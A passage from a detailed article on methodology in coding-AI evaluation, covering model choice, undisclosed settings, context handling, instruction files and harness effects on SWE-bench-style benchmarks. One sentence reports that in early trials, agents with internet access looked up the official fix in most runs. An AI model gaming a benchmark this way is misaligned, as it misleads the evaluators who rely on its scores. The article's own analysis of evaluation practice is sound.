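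That pair also barely qualifies. The audit's data puts the two releases exactly 90 days apart, but they are 91 days apart by OpenAI's own date for GPT-4. Correcting that date reduces the median to 8.54. The gap also can't be negative, because the audit counts only papers where the tested model had a stronger sibling. The figure therefore measures the gap when researchers do choose a weaker tier, mostly for models from 2023. It is little evidence of how often coding researchers choose a weak tier today.

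### What coding papers leave out

Only 5% of the 647 coding papers with full text give the date of their tests, compared with 28% of medical papers. Without the date, readers often can't work out which model a product name referred to.

Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers disclose six settings: reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, harness, the use of several agents, and prompting strategy. Coding papers do better than those in any other field, but only 2.42% disclose every setting that applies to their model, compared with 1.18% across all fields and none of the 705 education papers. Authors usually describe their prompts (71.9% of papers) but rarely mention whether the model had tools (5.6%). Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% say whether it was on.

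A study that doesn't mention tools may still have provided them, and a study that describes its prompt may have used a bad prompt. The disclosure figures therefore can't show how much performance the studies missed, but they do show that readers usually can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or its set-up. The set-up can have a very large effect on a coding agent's score, as GPT-4's results in two harnesses showed.

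### From one model to "AI"

In 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusion is about AI or language models in general rather than the models tested. A conclusion counts as general if its grammatical subject is a phrase like "LLMs like ChatGPT-4", and as specific if the subject is a phrase like "the LLM tested". The odds of a general conclusion rise by about 23% with each publication year.

DeepSeek V4 Flash recognised only about three quarters of the abstracts that people had labelled as general, so Gringras and Salahshoor corrected its count using the hand-labelled papers. The corrected share is 50.2% with one researcher's labels as the reference and 58.6% with the other's. The measure also counts a conclusion about "AI" the same whether the study tested ten leading models or one old model, although the conclusion is better founded in the first case.

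The researchers also combined the three problems into one measure. A paper fails if it tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, either left out a key setting or used a bare set-up, and drew a general conclusion without a human comparison. 8.9% of papers fail, but the calculation leaves out coding papers because the researchers did not expect papers in that field to include a human comparison.

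Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions about AI performance tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. After adjusting for field, year and journal, the negative papers used models 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. The labels for positive and negative conclusions were less reliable than the researchers' plan required, which makes a small difference harder to detect. A gap of several points is still very unlikely, so readers can't dismiss the negative papers as a group for testing weaker models.

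The researchers reran none of the studies, and they warn that a study's findings aren't necessarily wrong because it tested a model well behind the frontier. A finding about an old model can also hold for a new one. Differences in ability hardly show on very easy tasks, so a study that used simple programming exercises might have reported nearly the same score with the best model of its day.

### Nine steps from 80.8% to 9.9%

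To illustrate how the effects of an old model and a poor set-up could combine, Gringras and Salahshoor started with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and lowered it in nine steps. At each step, they multiplied the score by the share of performance they estimated would remain.

| Step | Evidence for the estimate | Share kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | – | 80.8% |
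| 1. Reasoning off | Claude Opus 4 without reasoning | 0.90 | 72.5% |
| 2. Lower tier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning | 0.88 | 63.7% |
| 3. Simpler harness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent, a research harness | 0.53 | 33.6% |
| 4. No tools | GPT-4o in SWE-agent | 0.69 | 23.2% |
| 5. Older version | Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0% and 33.4% | 0.68 | 15.8% |
| 6. Another developer's model | GPT-4o against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a reduced penalty | 0.90 | 14.2% |
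| 7. Plain prompt | Studies of mathematics and reasoning | 0.87 | 12.4% |
| 8. Default sampling | Studies of mathematics and reasoning | 0.90 | 11.1% |
| 9. Smaller budget | Typical budgets for agents | 0.90 | 10.0% |

The scores after step 4 come from multiplying the shares. Gringras and Salahshoor give a final score of 9.9%, about 12% of the starting score.

No one has tested a model with all nine changes, so the 9.9% is a calculated product and can't replace a measurement. Only the first three steps use direct measurements on SWE-bench Verified, and even those change the model as well as the setting. Step 1 is meant to show the effect of turning reasoning off, but it compares Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4, so some of the drop comes from using an older model. Step 3, the largest at 30 points, changes the harness but also moves from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the weaker Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so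 the data can't separate the two effects.

Step 4 is described as removing tools, but it compares two developers' models in the same harness, and both had tools. Steps 7 and 8 are based on studies of other kinds of work.

Some losses probably count more than once, because the first three steps already replace the model with older ones and step 5 subtracts another loss for an older version.

Multiplying the shares also treats the steps as independent, like the stylised calculation in the first section, although the losses can overlap. A share measured at one score may also not apply at another. Step 5 relies on a fall from 49.0% to 33.4%, which is a factor of 0.68 or a loss of about 0.65 log-odds. For a model that scores 80.8%, multiplying by 0.68 would give 55%, while the same loss of log-odds would give 69%.

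The researchers present the calculation only as an illustration. To measure how much each handicap lowers performance, an evaluator has to keep the model the same and change one thing at a time, as in the controlled harness experiments in the section on tools.

### The case for testing ordinary models

Cost is one good reason to test a model that is not the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a leading reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller one from the same developer. At the average costs in the Kotlin test described earlier, running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $10 with GPT-6 Luna, $420 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $1,565 with GPT-6 Astra. A university group could probably afford any of these once, but comparing ten prompts would cost ten times as much.

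A limited budget can explain why researchers test a cheap model, but it is no reason to keep testing an old one such as GPT-4o, because cheap new models are available.

Reproducibility is a better reason to test older models. A developer can change or withdraw a closed model, while researchers can rerun an open-weight model years later. Testing an older model also lets researchers compare their results directly with earlier papers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes and Angermeir, 2025) lists rapidly changing models, undisclosed training data and variation in a model's answers from run to run as threats to reproducibility.

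Ordinary models may also suit the research question, most obviously when the aim is to estimate typical output. A researcher who wants to know whether showing a model the project's tests improves its repairs needs to compare the same model with and without the tests. That model doesn't have to be the strongest, although the effect may differ in a stronger one.

Independent research is still useful even when it is published slowly. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), UCLA law professor Julia Powles argues that peer-reviewed studies are needed because the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. A study of an outdated model also keeps much of its value if its tasks and code are published, because others can then run the same test on newer models.

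Gringras and Salahshoor accept much of this. They blame no individual authors and describe the pattern as the predictable result of prices, slow review and old reporting habits, though they don't estimate how much each contributes. The disagreement is therefore about the conclusions authors draw. Cost and reproducibility can justify testing GPT-4o, but not concluding from the results that "AI" is unable to do a task. If the budget allows, running one leading model on a sample of the same tasks would show how far the result depends on the choice of model.

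### Reporting checklists

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and want journals to reject papers without review if they omit any of three items. These are the exact model version, whether the paper's claims are about the frontier or a model in ordinary use, and whether reasoning was on. A coding paper could cover all three in two sentences: "We tested Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning on. We chose it as an example of a low-cost model, and our results do not describe the strongest models available."

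The proposal's rule for rejecting papers differs from the one in a separate specification of the same checklist, which requires the model version and the test date. The researchers have not yet reconciled the two. Under the separate specification, 95% of the coding papers with full text would fail on the date alone.

Software engineering already has its own guidelines for studies involving language models. *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs* (Wagner, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2024) presented an early set, covering both studies that use language models as a research tool and studies that evaluate tools built on them. Baltes and Angermeir followed with a larger effort by 22 researchers, which produced eight guidelines, a classification of seven types of study, and a table showing which guidelines apply to each type.

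| Part of the study | VERSIO-AI | Software-engineering guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, test dates, tier and reason for choosing it | Version, configuration and customisation |
| Context | Prompting strategy, retrieval | Prompt design, prompts and logs |
| Tools | Tool use, agent framework | Design of the system around the model |
| Effort and repetition | Reasoning effort, sampling settings, runs per item | No separate guideline |
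| Comparison | Type and version of comparator | Baseline models, human validation |
| Conclusions | Declared scope, match between evidence and conclusion | Limitations |

The two overlap a good deal, but VERSIO-AI asks only for the prompting strategy, while the other asks for prompts and logs, which help other researchers repeat a study or find out why a run failed. VERSIO-AI is more useful for judging whether a result is evidence about frontier performance, because it requires authors to justify the tier and limit their conclusions accordingly. A coding study could follow both with little extra work.

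Checklists don't ensure good reporting, however. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% said whether the model had web access. Authors may well supply the easy items and skip the ones that affect the score most. Gringras and Salahshoor give *LiveCodeBench Pro* by Zheng and colleagues (2025) as an example of good practice in coding. It lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning as separate entries and notes that the model had no tools when the researchers used it through the developer's API.

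Both checklists need additions for coding agents. VERSIO-AI's 13 items don't cover the limit on steps, time or money, whether the agent could run the project's tests, or how the graders decided that a task was solved. Under the software-engineering guidelines, authors could report these with the system design or the metrics, but no guideline is specifically about them. Two studies could therefore satisfy every item, report the same model and harness, and still get very different scores because one gave the agent ten minutes and the other gave it three hours.

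## Context: what the model is told and can see

Both checklists ask authors to describe their prompts, but the prompt is only part of what a coding agent reads. A model's context is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. In a coding task, this text comes from five places:

- the request, such as a bug report
- the repository, meaning the project's code and tests, of which the model sees the files it opens
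- documentation and conventions, such as how to run the tests
- past discussion, including comments on the issue and earlier changes
- the history of the run itself, with every command, result and reply so far

Benchmarks differ in how much context they supply. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench Verified supplies only the issue and the old code. Requests at work often rely on much more. Researchers at Meta reviewed 132 prompts that the company's developers had given to coding agents. RDEL's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, a newsletter article about the study, reports that the prompts assumed knowledge of the company, used internal vocabulary and referred to earlier changes by identifier. A model that can't look up those changes may fail no matter how well it writes code.

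### When the context window fills

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The model remembers nothing between steps, so the harness normally sends it the whole history each time. If the instructions and the issue take up $b$ tokens and each step adds $r$ tokens on average, a window of $W$ tokens has room for about

$$n=\frac{W-b}{r}$$

steps. With 4,000 tokens at the start and 800 more per step, a window of 20,480 tokens fills after about 20 steps, and one of 262,144 tokens after about 320.

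When a conversation reaches its length limit, some harnesses end the run, even if the repair is half finished. Others compress the history, either by having a model summarise it or by cutting old results, and then continue. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) set one agent to compress its conversation at 60% of a 256,000-token window. Compression can remove a detail that the model needs later. Keeping everything also has a drawback, since Liu and colleagues found that models often make poor use of material in the middle of a long prompt (cited in Khatri, 2026, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*).

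Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, measured how much a harness's handling of conversation history can matter. Lewis built a harness called Yuj and ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest of the seven models in Liu and Han's comparison of harnesses, on the same tasks under two configurations. In the control runs, Yuj sent the full conversation at every step and ended the run when the context window was full.

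In the treatment runs, Yuj shortened old tool results once the prompt reached half the context window. It kept the four newest results whole and cut the rest to their beginning and end, keeping less text from older results. In one run it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. Yuj also detected stalled work, such as the same command failing repeatedly, and told the model to try something else. A few fixed rules prevented predictable mistakes with commands.

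On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a 20,480-token window and 480 seconds per attempt, the control completely solved 43 tasks and the treatment completely solved 72. The treatment solved 34 tasks that the control didn't, but failed on 5 that the control solved.

| Benchmark | Window (tokens) | Tasks | Solved, control | Solved, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 | 169 | 43 | 72 |
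| SWE-bench Verified | 43,008 | 169 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 262,144 | 169 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49,152 | 316 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 262,144 | 316 | 101 | 99 |

With the widest window, fewer than 1% of tasks reached the limit and the treatment's advantage disappeared. The control solved 59 more tasks in the widest window than in the smallest, and the treatment recovered about half of that loss when working in the smallest window. Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, so other small changes may have affected the comparison between them.

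A third benchmark, FeatureBench, was too hard for the model to show a clear effect on complete solutions. These went from 2 to 3 of 183 in a tight window and stayed at 5 in a wide one. However, the average share of target tests the model's code passed rose from 11% to 20% in the tight window and from 24% to 31% in the wide one.

Lewis then tried the same settings on three other open-weight models with the smallest window. Solutions rose from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8 and from 16 to 25 for Nemotron. Nemotron's gain could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

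This is one author's test of the author's own harness, with one run per task in each configuration. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a split of 34 to 5, and Lewis published the outcome of every task so that others can check it. The size of the gain is less certain, for several reasons:

- The control is a weak opponent, because it stops when the window is full. Lewis did not compare the treatment with a harness that summarises the history.
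- Lewis chose the settings after earlier runs on tasks from the same benchmarks.
- The treatment runs took about twice as many steps (6,517 against 3,280), so part of the gain comes from letting the model work longer.
- The design can't separate the effect of shortening from that of the stall detector.

All four models were open-weight and compressed to run on local machines, so the results may not carry over to the strongest closed models. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 50 of 60 tasks in Claude Code's default set-up, and 53, 48 and 51 with three different add-ons meant to save tokens. Each task was run only once, so differences this small are probably noise.

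To estimate frontier performance, the evaluator should use the model's largest context window and report how many runs reached the limit. If many did, the score partly measures how the harness handles a full window.

### What the request gives away

FrontierCode and Real-SWE both aim to give an agent roughly what a person doing the job would have, and they go about it differently.

| | SWE-bench Verified | FrontierCode | Real-SWE |
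|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Title and body of an issue | Short description of the change | A paragraph on what the business needs |
| Code | Public project | Public project | Private code licensed from a company |
| Conventions | Whatever the repository contains | Also the maintainers' guidelines on tests, linting (automatic style checks) and style | Company rules that the agent finds in the code and tools |

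Cognition keeps FrontierCode's task descriptions to about a third the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro and expects the agent to infer the rest. One C++ task is to write a function `LOG_WARNING()` that adds a prefix to warnings, and to use it for every warning in the code. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The printed text is the same, but the solution fails because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would not affect those lines.

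The task description contains no rule about long warnings. A contributor could infer one from the function's purpose, though some reviewers would probably have accepted Opus's version. FrontierCode therefore measures judgment as well as correctness, so a model can score low even if its code works.

Specific Labs gives an example of a Real-SWE request in which a company's invoices are going out without tax. Some of its business customers set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside service and some collect no tax, while certain buyers are exempt everywhere. The agent has to find out how the code stores these settings, and it can call test versions of the outside services. Specific Labs accepts a request as fair if every behaviour the grading program checks is either stated or reasonably discoverable.

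A prompt with more detail than a contributor would get can inflate a score. If the prompt names the file to edit, the functions to write and the special cases to handle, its author has already done part of the task. The score then reflects the work of both the model and the prompt writer. That may be what a company with careful prompt writers wants to know, but it overstates what the model can do from a bug report alone. A prompt with too little detail can lower a score, because the model has to guess facts that any contributor would know.

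Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that scores fell from FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.0, by 9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 19 points for Grok 4.7. These drops are weak evidence about the effect of prompts, because Cognition also made the tasks larger and the grading stricter.

A prompt that contains only one function hides the rest of the project, including the code that calls the function, but it also tells the model exactly where to work. A fair test of the effect of such prompts would run one model on the same tasks with the function alone and then with the whole repository, keeping the tools the same. GPT-4's score increase between two harnesses on SWE-bench Lite is only loosely comparable, because the second harness changed both what the model could see and what it could do.

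Training data is another source of context. A model may have learned about a popular public project in training, but is less likely to know a private one. Scale Labs reports that on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of those from private code, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. These gaps may also arise because the private tasks are harder.

### Do instruction files help?

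Many projects now keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads into the context at the start. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of these two files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. The files typically describe the project's layout, its test commands and its style rules.

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the largest controlled test. They took 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had none. Four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, tried each task once without a file and once with a model-generated file. The agents also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own files.

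Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the other tasks, but neither change was statistically significant. They raised the cost by 20% and 23%, respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). A rough calculation from that p-value suggests the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of one point to a gain of six.

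The agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instructions mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Project overviews did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

Khatri tested two newer agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on 17 tasks from three Python projects, with three runs per task. Claude Code solved 53.3% without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The sample is too small to detect a modest effect. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

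Khatri examined the failed runs that came closest to passing and found mistakes in design or logic that no line in the file would have prevented. The file did save work on one project, where it included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 2.4 times per run with the file, compared with 3.7 without it.

Both studies judged the code by hidden tests, which mostly don't check style or conventions. Instruction files could matter more on a benchmark like FrontierCode, where breaking the project's conventions can lower the score. An evaluator should include an instruction file that the project's developers wrote, since contributors' agents would have it too, but has little reason to generate one.

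### Matching the context to a contributor's

A practical way to choose the context is to start from what a competent contributor would have had on the day the work began.

1. List it. This usually includes the issue and its comments, the repository at that date, the guide for contributors, any instruction file and the public documentation of the libraries that the project uses.
2. Supply exactly that. Delete anything written later, above all the project's later history, which contains the real fix. Khatri removed only the future commits, while Gloaguen and colleagues removed the whole history. Removing only future commits is closer to a contributor's position, because people often read old changes to understand the code.
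3. Compare the hidden tests with the list. For every name, message or behaviour that they check, find where the agent could learn it.
4. Record what was withheld and what was added. For example, a contributor can put a question to a maintainer, and most agents under test cannot.

To find the highest possible score, the evaluator can add a second condition with a more detailed prompt and report it separately.

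OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a fault in a SWE-bench Verified task that the third step would have caught. The task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user reports that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program, ignores type hints such as `a: str`, which means that `a` should hold text. The user would like the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

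The hidden tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation` from one of pylint's files. That function did not exist before the official fix, and the issue doesn't mention it. If an agent solves the problem with a function of another name, Python can't load the test file and none of its tests run, so the attempt fails. Suppose a model writes a working fix 80% of the time and happens to choose the right name in one out of ten of those fixes. Its measured success rate would be 8%.

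A model that remembers the official fix from its training could pass more easily. OpenAI saw something similar on a Django task. The tests needed a parameter that the task description did not explicitly require, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

A contributor working on the pylint task would have the issue, the old code and its tests, none of which gives the function names that the evaluation's tests import. The evaluator could add those names to the prompt, which would make the task solvable but also reveal part of the official design. A better option would be to rewrite the evaluation's tests so that they run pyreverse on a small program and check the diagram. Those tests should accept either `String` or `str` as the type, since the user wrote "something like" `a : String` and Python calls the type `str`.

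## Tools: the software around the model

An agent needs a harness, the software that lets it open files, change them and run tests. Developers compete on harnesses as well as models. Z.ai, for example, advertises its harness as 2.4 points better than Claude Code with the same model. Researchers disagree about how much a harness adds, and published comparisons of one model in two harnesses show gaps from zero to 48 points.

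### One step of a harness

A harness works in a loop. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one from scratch so that they could change its parts one at a time. In the sympy task from the first section, where the function `kernS` crashes, one step of such a harness might go like this:

1. The harness assembles the input. It contains the standing instructions, a list of tools with their arguments, the bug report, and everything that has happened so far.
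2. The model returns some reasoning and an action, such as a request to run `grep -n "kern" sympy/core/sympify.py`, which lists the lines that contain "kern".
3. The harness checks that it may run the command, runs it in an isolated copy of the project and collects the output. Fan and colleagues cut any output to 24,000 characters. After an edit to a Python file, their harness also runs a quick check and adds any errors to the result.
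4. The harness appends the action and its result to the history. Once the history reaches 60% of the usable context window, it replaces bulky old results with short placeholders. At 85%, it has the model summarise the oldest steps.
5. The harness checks its stop rules. The run ends when the model stops asking for actions, after 300 steps, or when the model has sent the same failing command eight times in a row.

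The next step then starts with a longer history. With $b$ tokens at the start, now including the tool list, and $r$ more per step, as in the earlier calculation of when a context window fills, a run of $n$ steps without trimming reads

$$I = nb + r\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a harness with very short instructions can still use the most tokens if it leads the model to take more steps. Liu and Han recorded such a case with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Code started at about 17,000 tokens, added 1,308 per step and took 104 steps, while the much lighter mini-SWE-agent started at about 1,400, added 1,037 and took 141. The formula gives 8.8 million tokens for Claude Code and 10.4 million for mini-SWE-agent.

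### One tool or many

Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, the command line, usually through a program called bash. Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for reading and editing files, and they give the model much longer instructions. The details below are from Liu and Han's set-up.

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Command line only | Command line, file reading, editing, search and others | Command line, file reading and editing |
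| Instructions and tool list | 800 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 16,600 tokens |
| History too long | Run ends | Removes old results, then summarises | Summarises |
| Model's reply hits the length limit | Never happened | Run ends | Asks the model to continue |
| Source code | Open | Open | Closed |

A model that uses the command line well can do everything with it, including editing files, so whether separate tools help depends on the model. Fan and colleagues ran four open-weight models with their full set of tools and with bash alone, once per task.

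| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | Bash only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools | Bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest model kept calling tools that the bash-only harness didn't have, and 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended that way. The largest Nemotron did slightly better with bash alone, at about half the cost on SWE-bench. Mistral lost 23 points on SWE-bench, where a third of its bash-only runs ended without editing any files, but it gained on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens on the command line. The Terminal-Bench differences are based on 89 tasks, and only the smallest model's difference is statistically significant.

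Liu and Han tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code with some of the tools removed. It solved 36, 35 and 35 of 45 hard tasks in three ordinary runs, 36 and 37 without the editing tools, and 34 without the command line. It also solved 34 with a release of Claude Code from a year earlier. None of these changes made a detectable difference, although 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate one.

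### Reports of large gains

Early evidence for large effects comes from older models. Kwa and colleagues warn in their paper on time horizons that better elicitation can make a very large difference, and METR spent two to three weeks of engineering on adapting harnesses for two of its models. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with thorough elicitation. These details come from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which reports a controlled experiment on newer models.

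GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, so it isn't a coding benchmark. Starace published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. The experiment had three harnesses:

- ReAct, a plain loop in which one model acts, sees the result and acts again
- a design with three roles, in which a planner divides the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater reviews the progress
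- a design in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt

Five models answered 139 questions in each harness, with three attempts per question. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst harnesses, at 28 points on the harder questions. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the strongest Claude model gained the most from the structured designs on the harder questions.

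A software fault stopped many of Opus's runs in the two structured harnesses. Starace gets a gap of 28 points by leaving those runs out and 14 by counting them as failures. The ReAct harness also had a web browser where the other two had web search and a text editor, so the gap reflects the choice of tools as well as the design of the loop. And a gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so it is above zero on average even when the harnesses are equally good.

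The most striking results for a commercial harness come from CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks that ask an agent to reproduce the findings of scientific papers by running their code. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests models in several harnesses, ran three Claude models in both Claude Code and CORE-Agent, a harness built for the benchmark. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects the results.

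| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 46.7% | 17.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | 35.6 points |

Each score comes from a single run, but Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Donahue also collected 64 cases in which one model had scores in two harnesses on the same benchmark. The median gap was 15.6 points. The largest was 48 points, for OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 6% in a general-purpose harness and 54% in SWE-agent on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The median overstates what an evaluator would gain by switching between two good harnesses, because Donahue used each model's highest and lowest scores for the cases from SWE-bench's own records. Many of the other cases compare a specialised harness with a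 generic one.

### Reports of small gains

In February 2026, METR tested whether its time horizon estimates were too low because it didn't use commercial harnesses. It had originally measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR harness. Triframe uses several model calls to propose actions and others to rate them, then runs only the highest-rated action. For the test, METR measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

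METR resampled its data many times and counted how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, roughly what chance would give, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million barely changed its result. Earlier METR trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major gains.

Judging from the transcripts, the reason may be that Claude Code and Codex are mostly meant for a person who watches and replies. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. METR thinks that a few changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might have helped moderately. Its time horizon estimates are also uncertain by about a factor of two, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

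Opus 4.5 is also the model that gained 35.6 points on CORE-Bench. The two results are compatible if that gain reflects CORE-Agent's weaknesses as much as Claude Code's strengths. METR compared Claude Code with a simple loop that already worked well on METR's tasks, and Claude Code did no better.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses, once on each of 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. Goose tended to stop when the model got stuck, while OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its steps.

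Vats and Golev's main result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is doubtful because Goose's reported total works out to roughly 750 tokens per step, too few for a harness that sends the instructions and the history at every step. The Goose figure probably leaves out tokens that are counted for the other harnesses, and Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the possible causes of the gap.

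The largest of these tests, with 642 tasks, is in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which ran three open-weight models in the harnesses mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi on a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

They also split up the variation in whether a run succeeded. The task accounted for 31.7% of it, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and the particular combination of model and harness for 0.36%. None of these explained the remaining 65%, which includes differences between one attempt and the next.

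The share is tiny partly because the models solved nearly everything. Kimi K3's 1.7-point range, at the top of the scale, is 0.57 in log-odds, not much less than the 0.72 for Inkling's 7.5-point range. The choice of harness could look more important for Kimi on a harder benchmark. Still, swapping among these three harnesses mattered much less in this analysis than swapping the model.

### Liu and Han's comparison with a rerun

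Most of these studies ran each configuration once, so they can't separate the effect of the harness from variation between runs. Liu and Han designed their study to separate the two. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model at least once with nothing changed. They reran five of the models in all three harnesses.

Liu and Han used the 45 hard and 445 easier tasks from the earlier comparison of tiers. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the easier ones. The agents could connect to the model but not to the rest of the internet. In early trials with internet access, agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the official fix in 71% of runs, and they discarded those results.

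On the hard tasks, no harness was best for every model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded across all runs of each configuration, excluding the few attempts lost to faults in the test equipment. The last column gives the largest change in the number of solved tasks from rerunning one of the three configurations.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Largest change in a rerun |
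|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.3% | 31.1% | 24.4% | 2 tasks |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 44.3% | 38.9% | 34.8% | 3 tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.9% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 2 tasks |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 45.6% | 42.2% | 40.0% | 3 tasks |
| HY4-Preview | 52.2% | 55.6% | 50.0% | 3 tasks |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.2% | 45.6% | 60.0% | 1 task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% | 1 task |

HY4-Preview's results show that a gap between harnesses in a single run can disappear in the next. In the first round, the model solved five more tasks with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a lead of 11 points. In the second, it solved 24 tasks with each of the three harnesses. Averaged over the seven models, the harnesses' scores were within 1.5 points of one another.

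The easier set is large enough to put a limit on how much the harnesses could differ. The next table gives the difference in points between each pair, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
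| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

In eight of the twelve comparisons, the whole interval lies within five points of zero. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Liu and Han planned a limit of ten points but tightened it to five after the runs, to match what the task set could detect.

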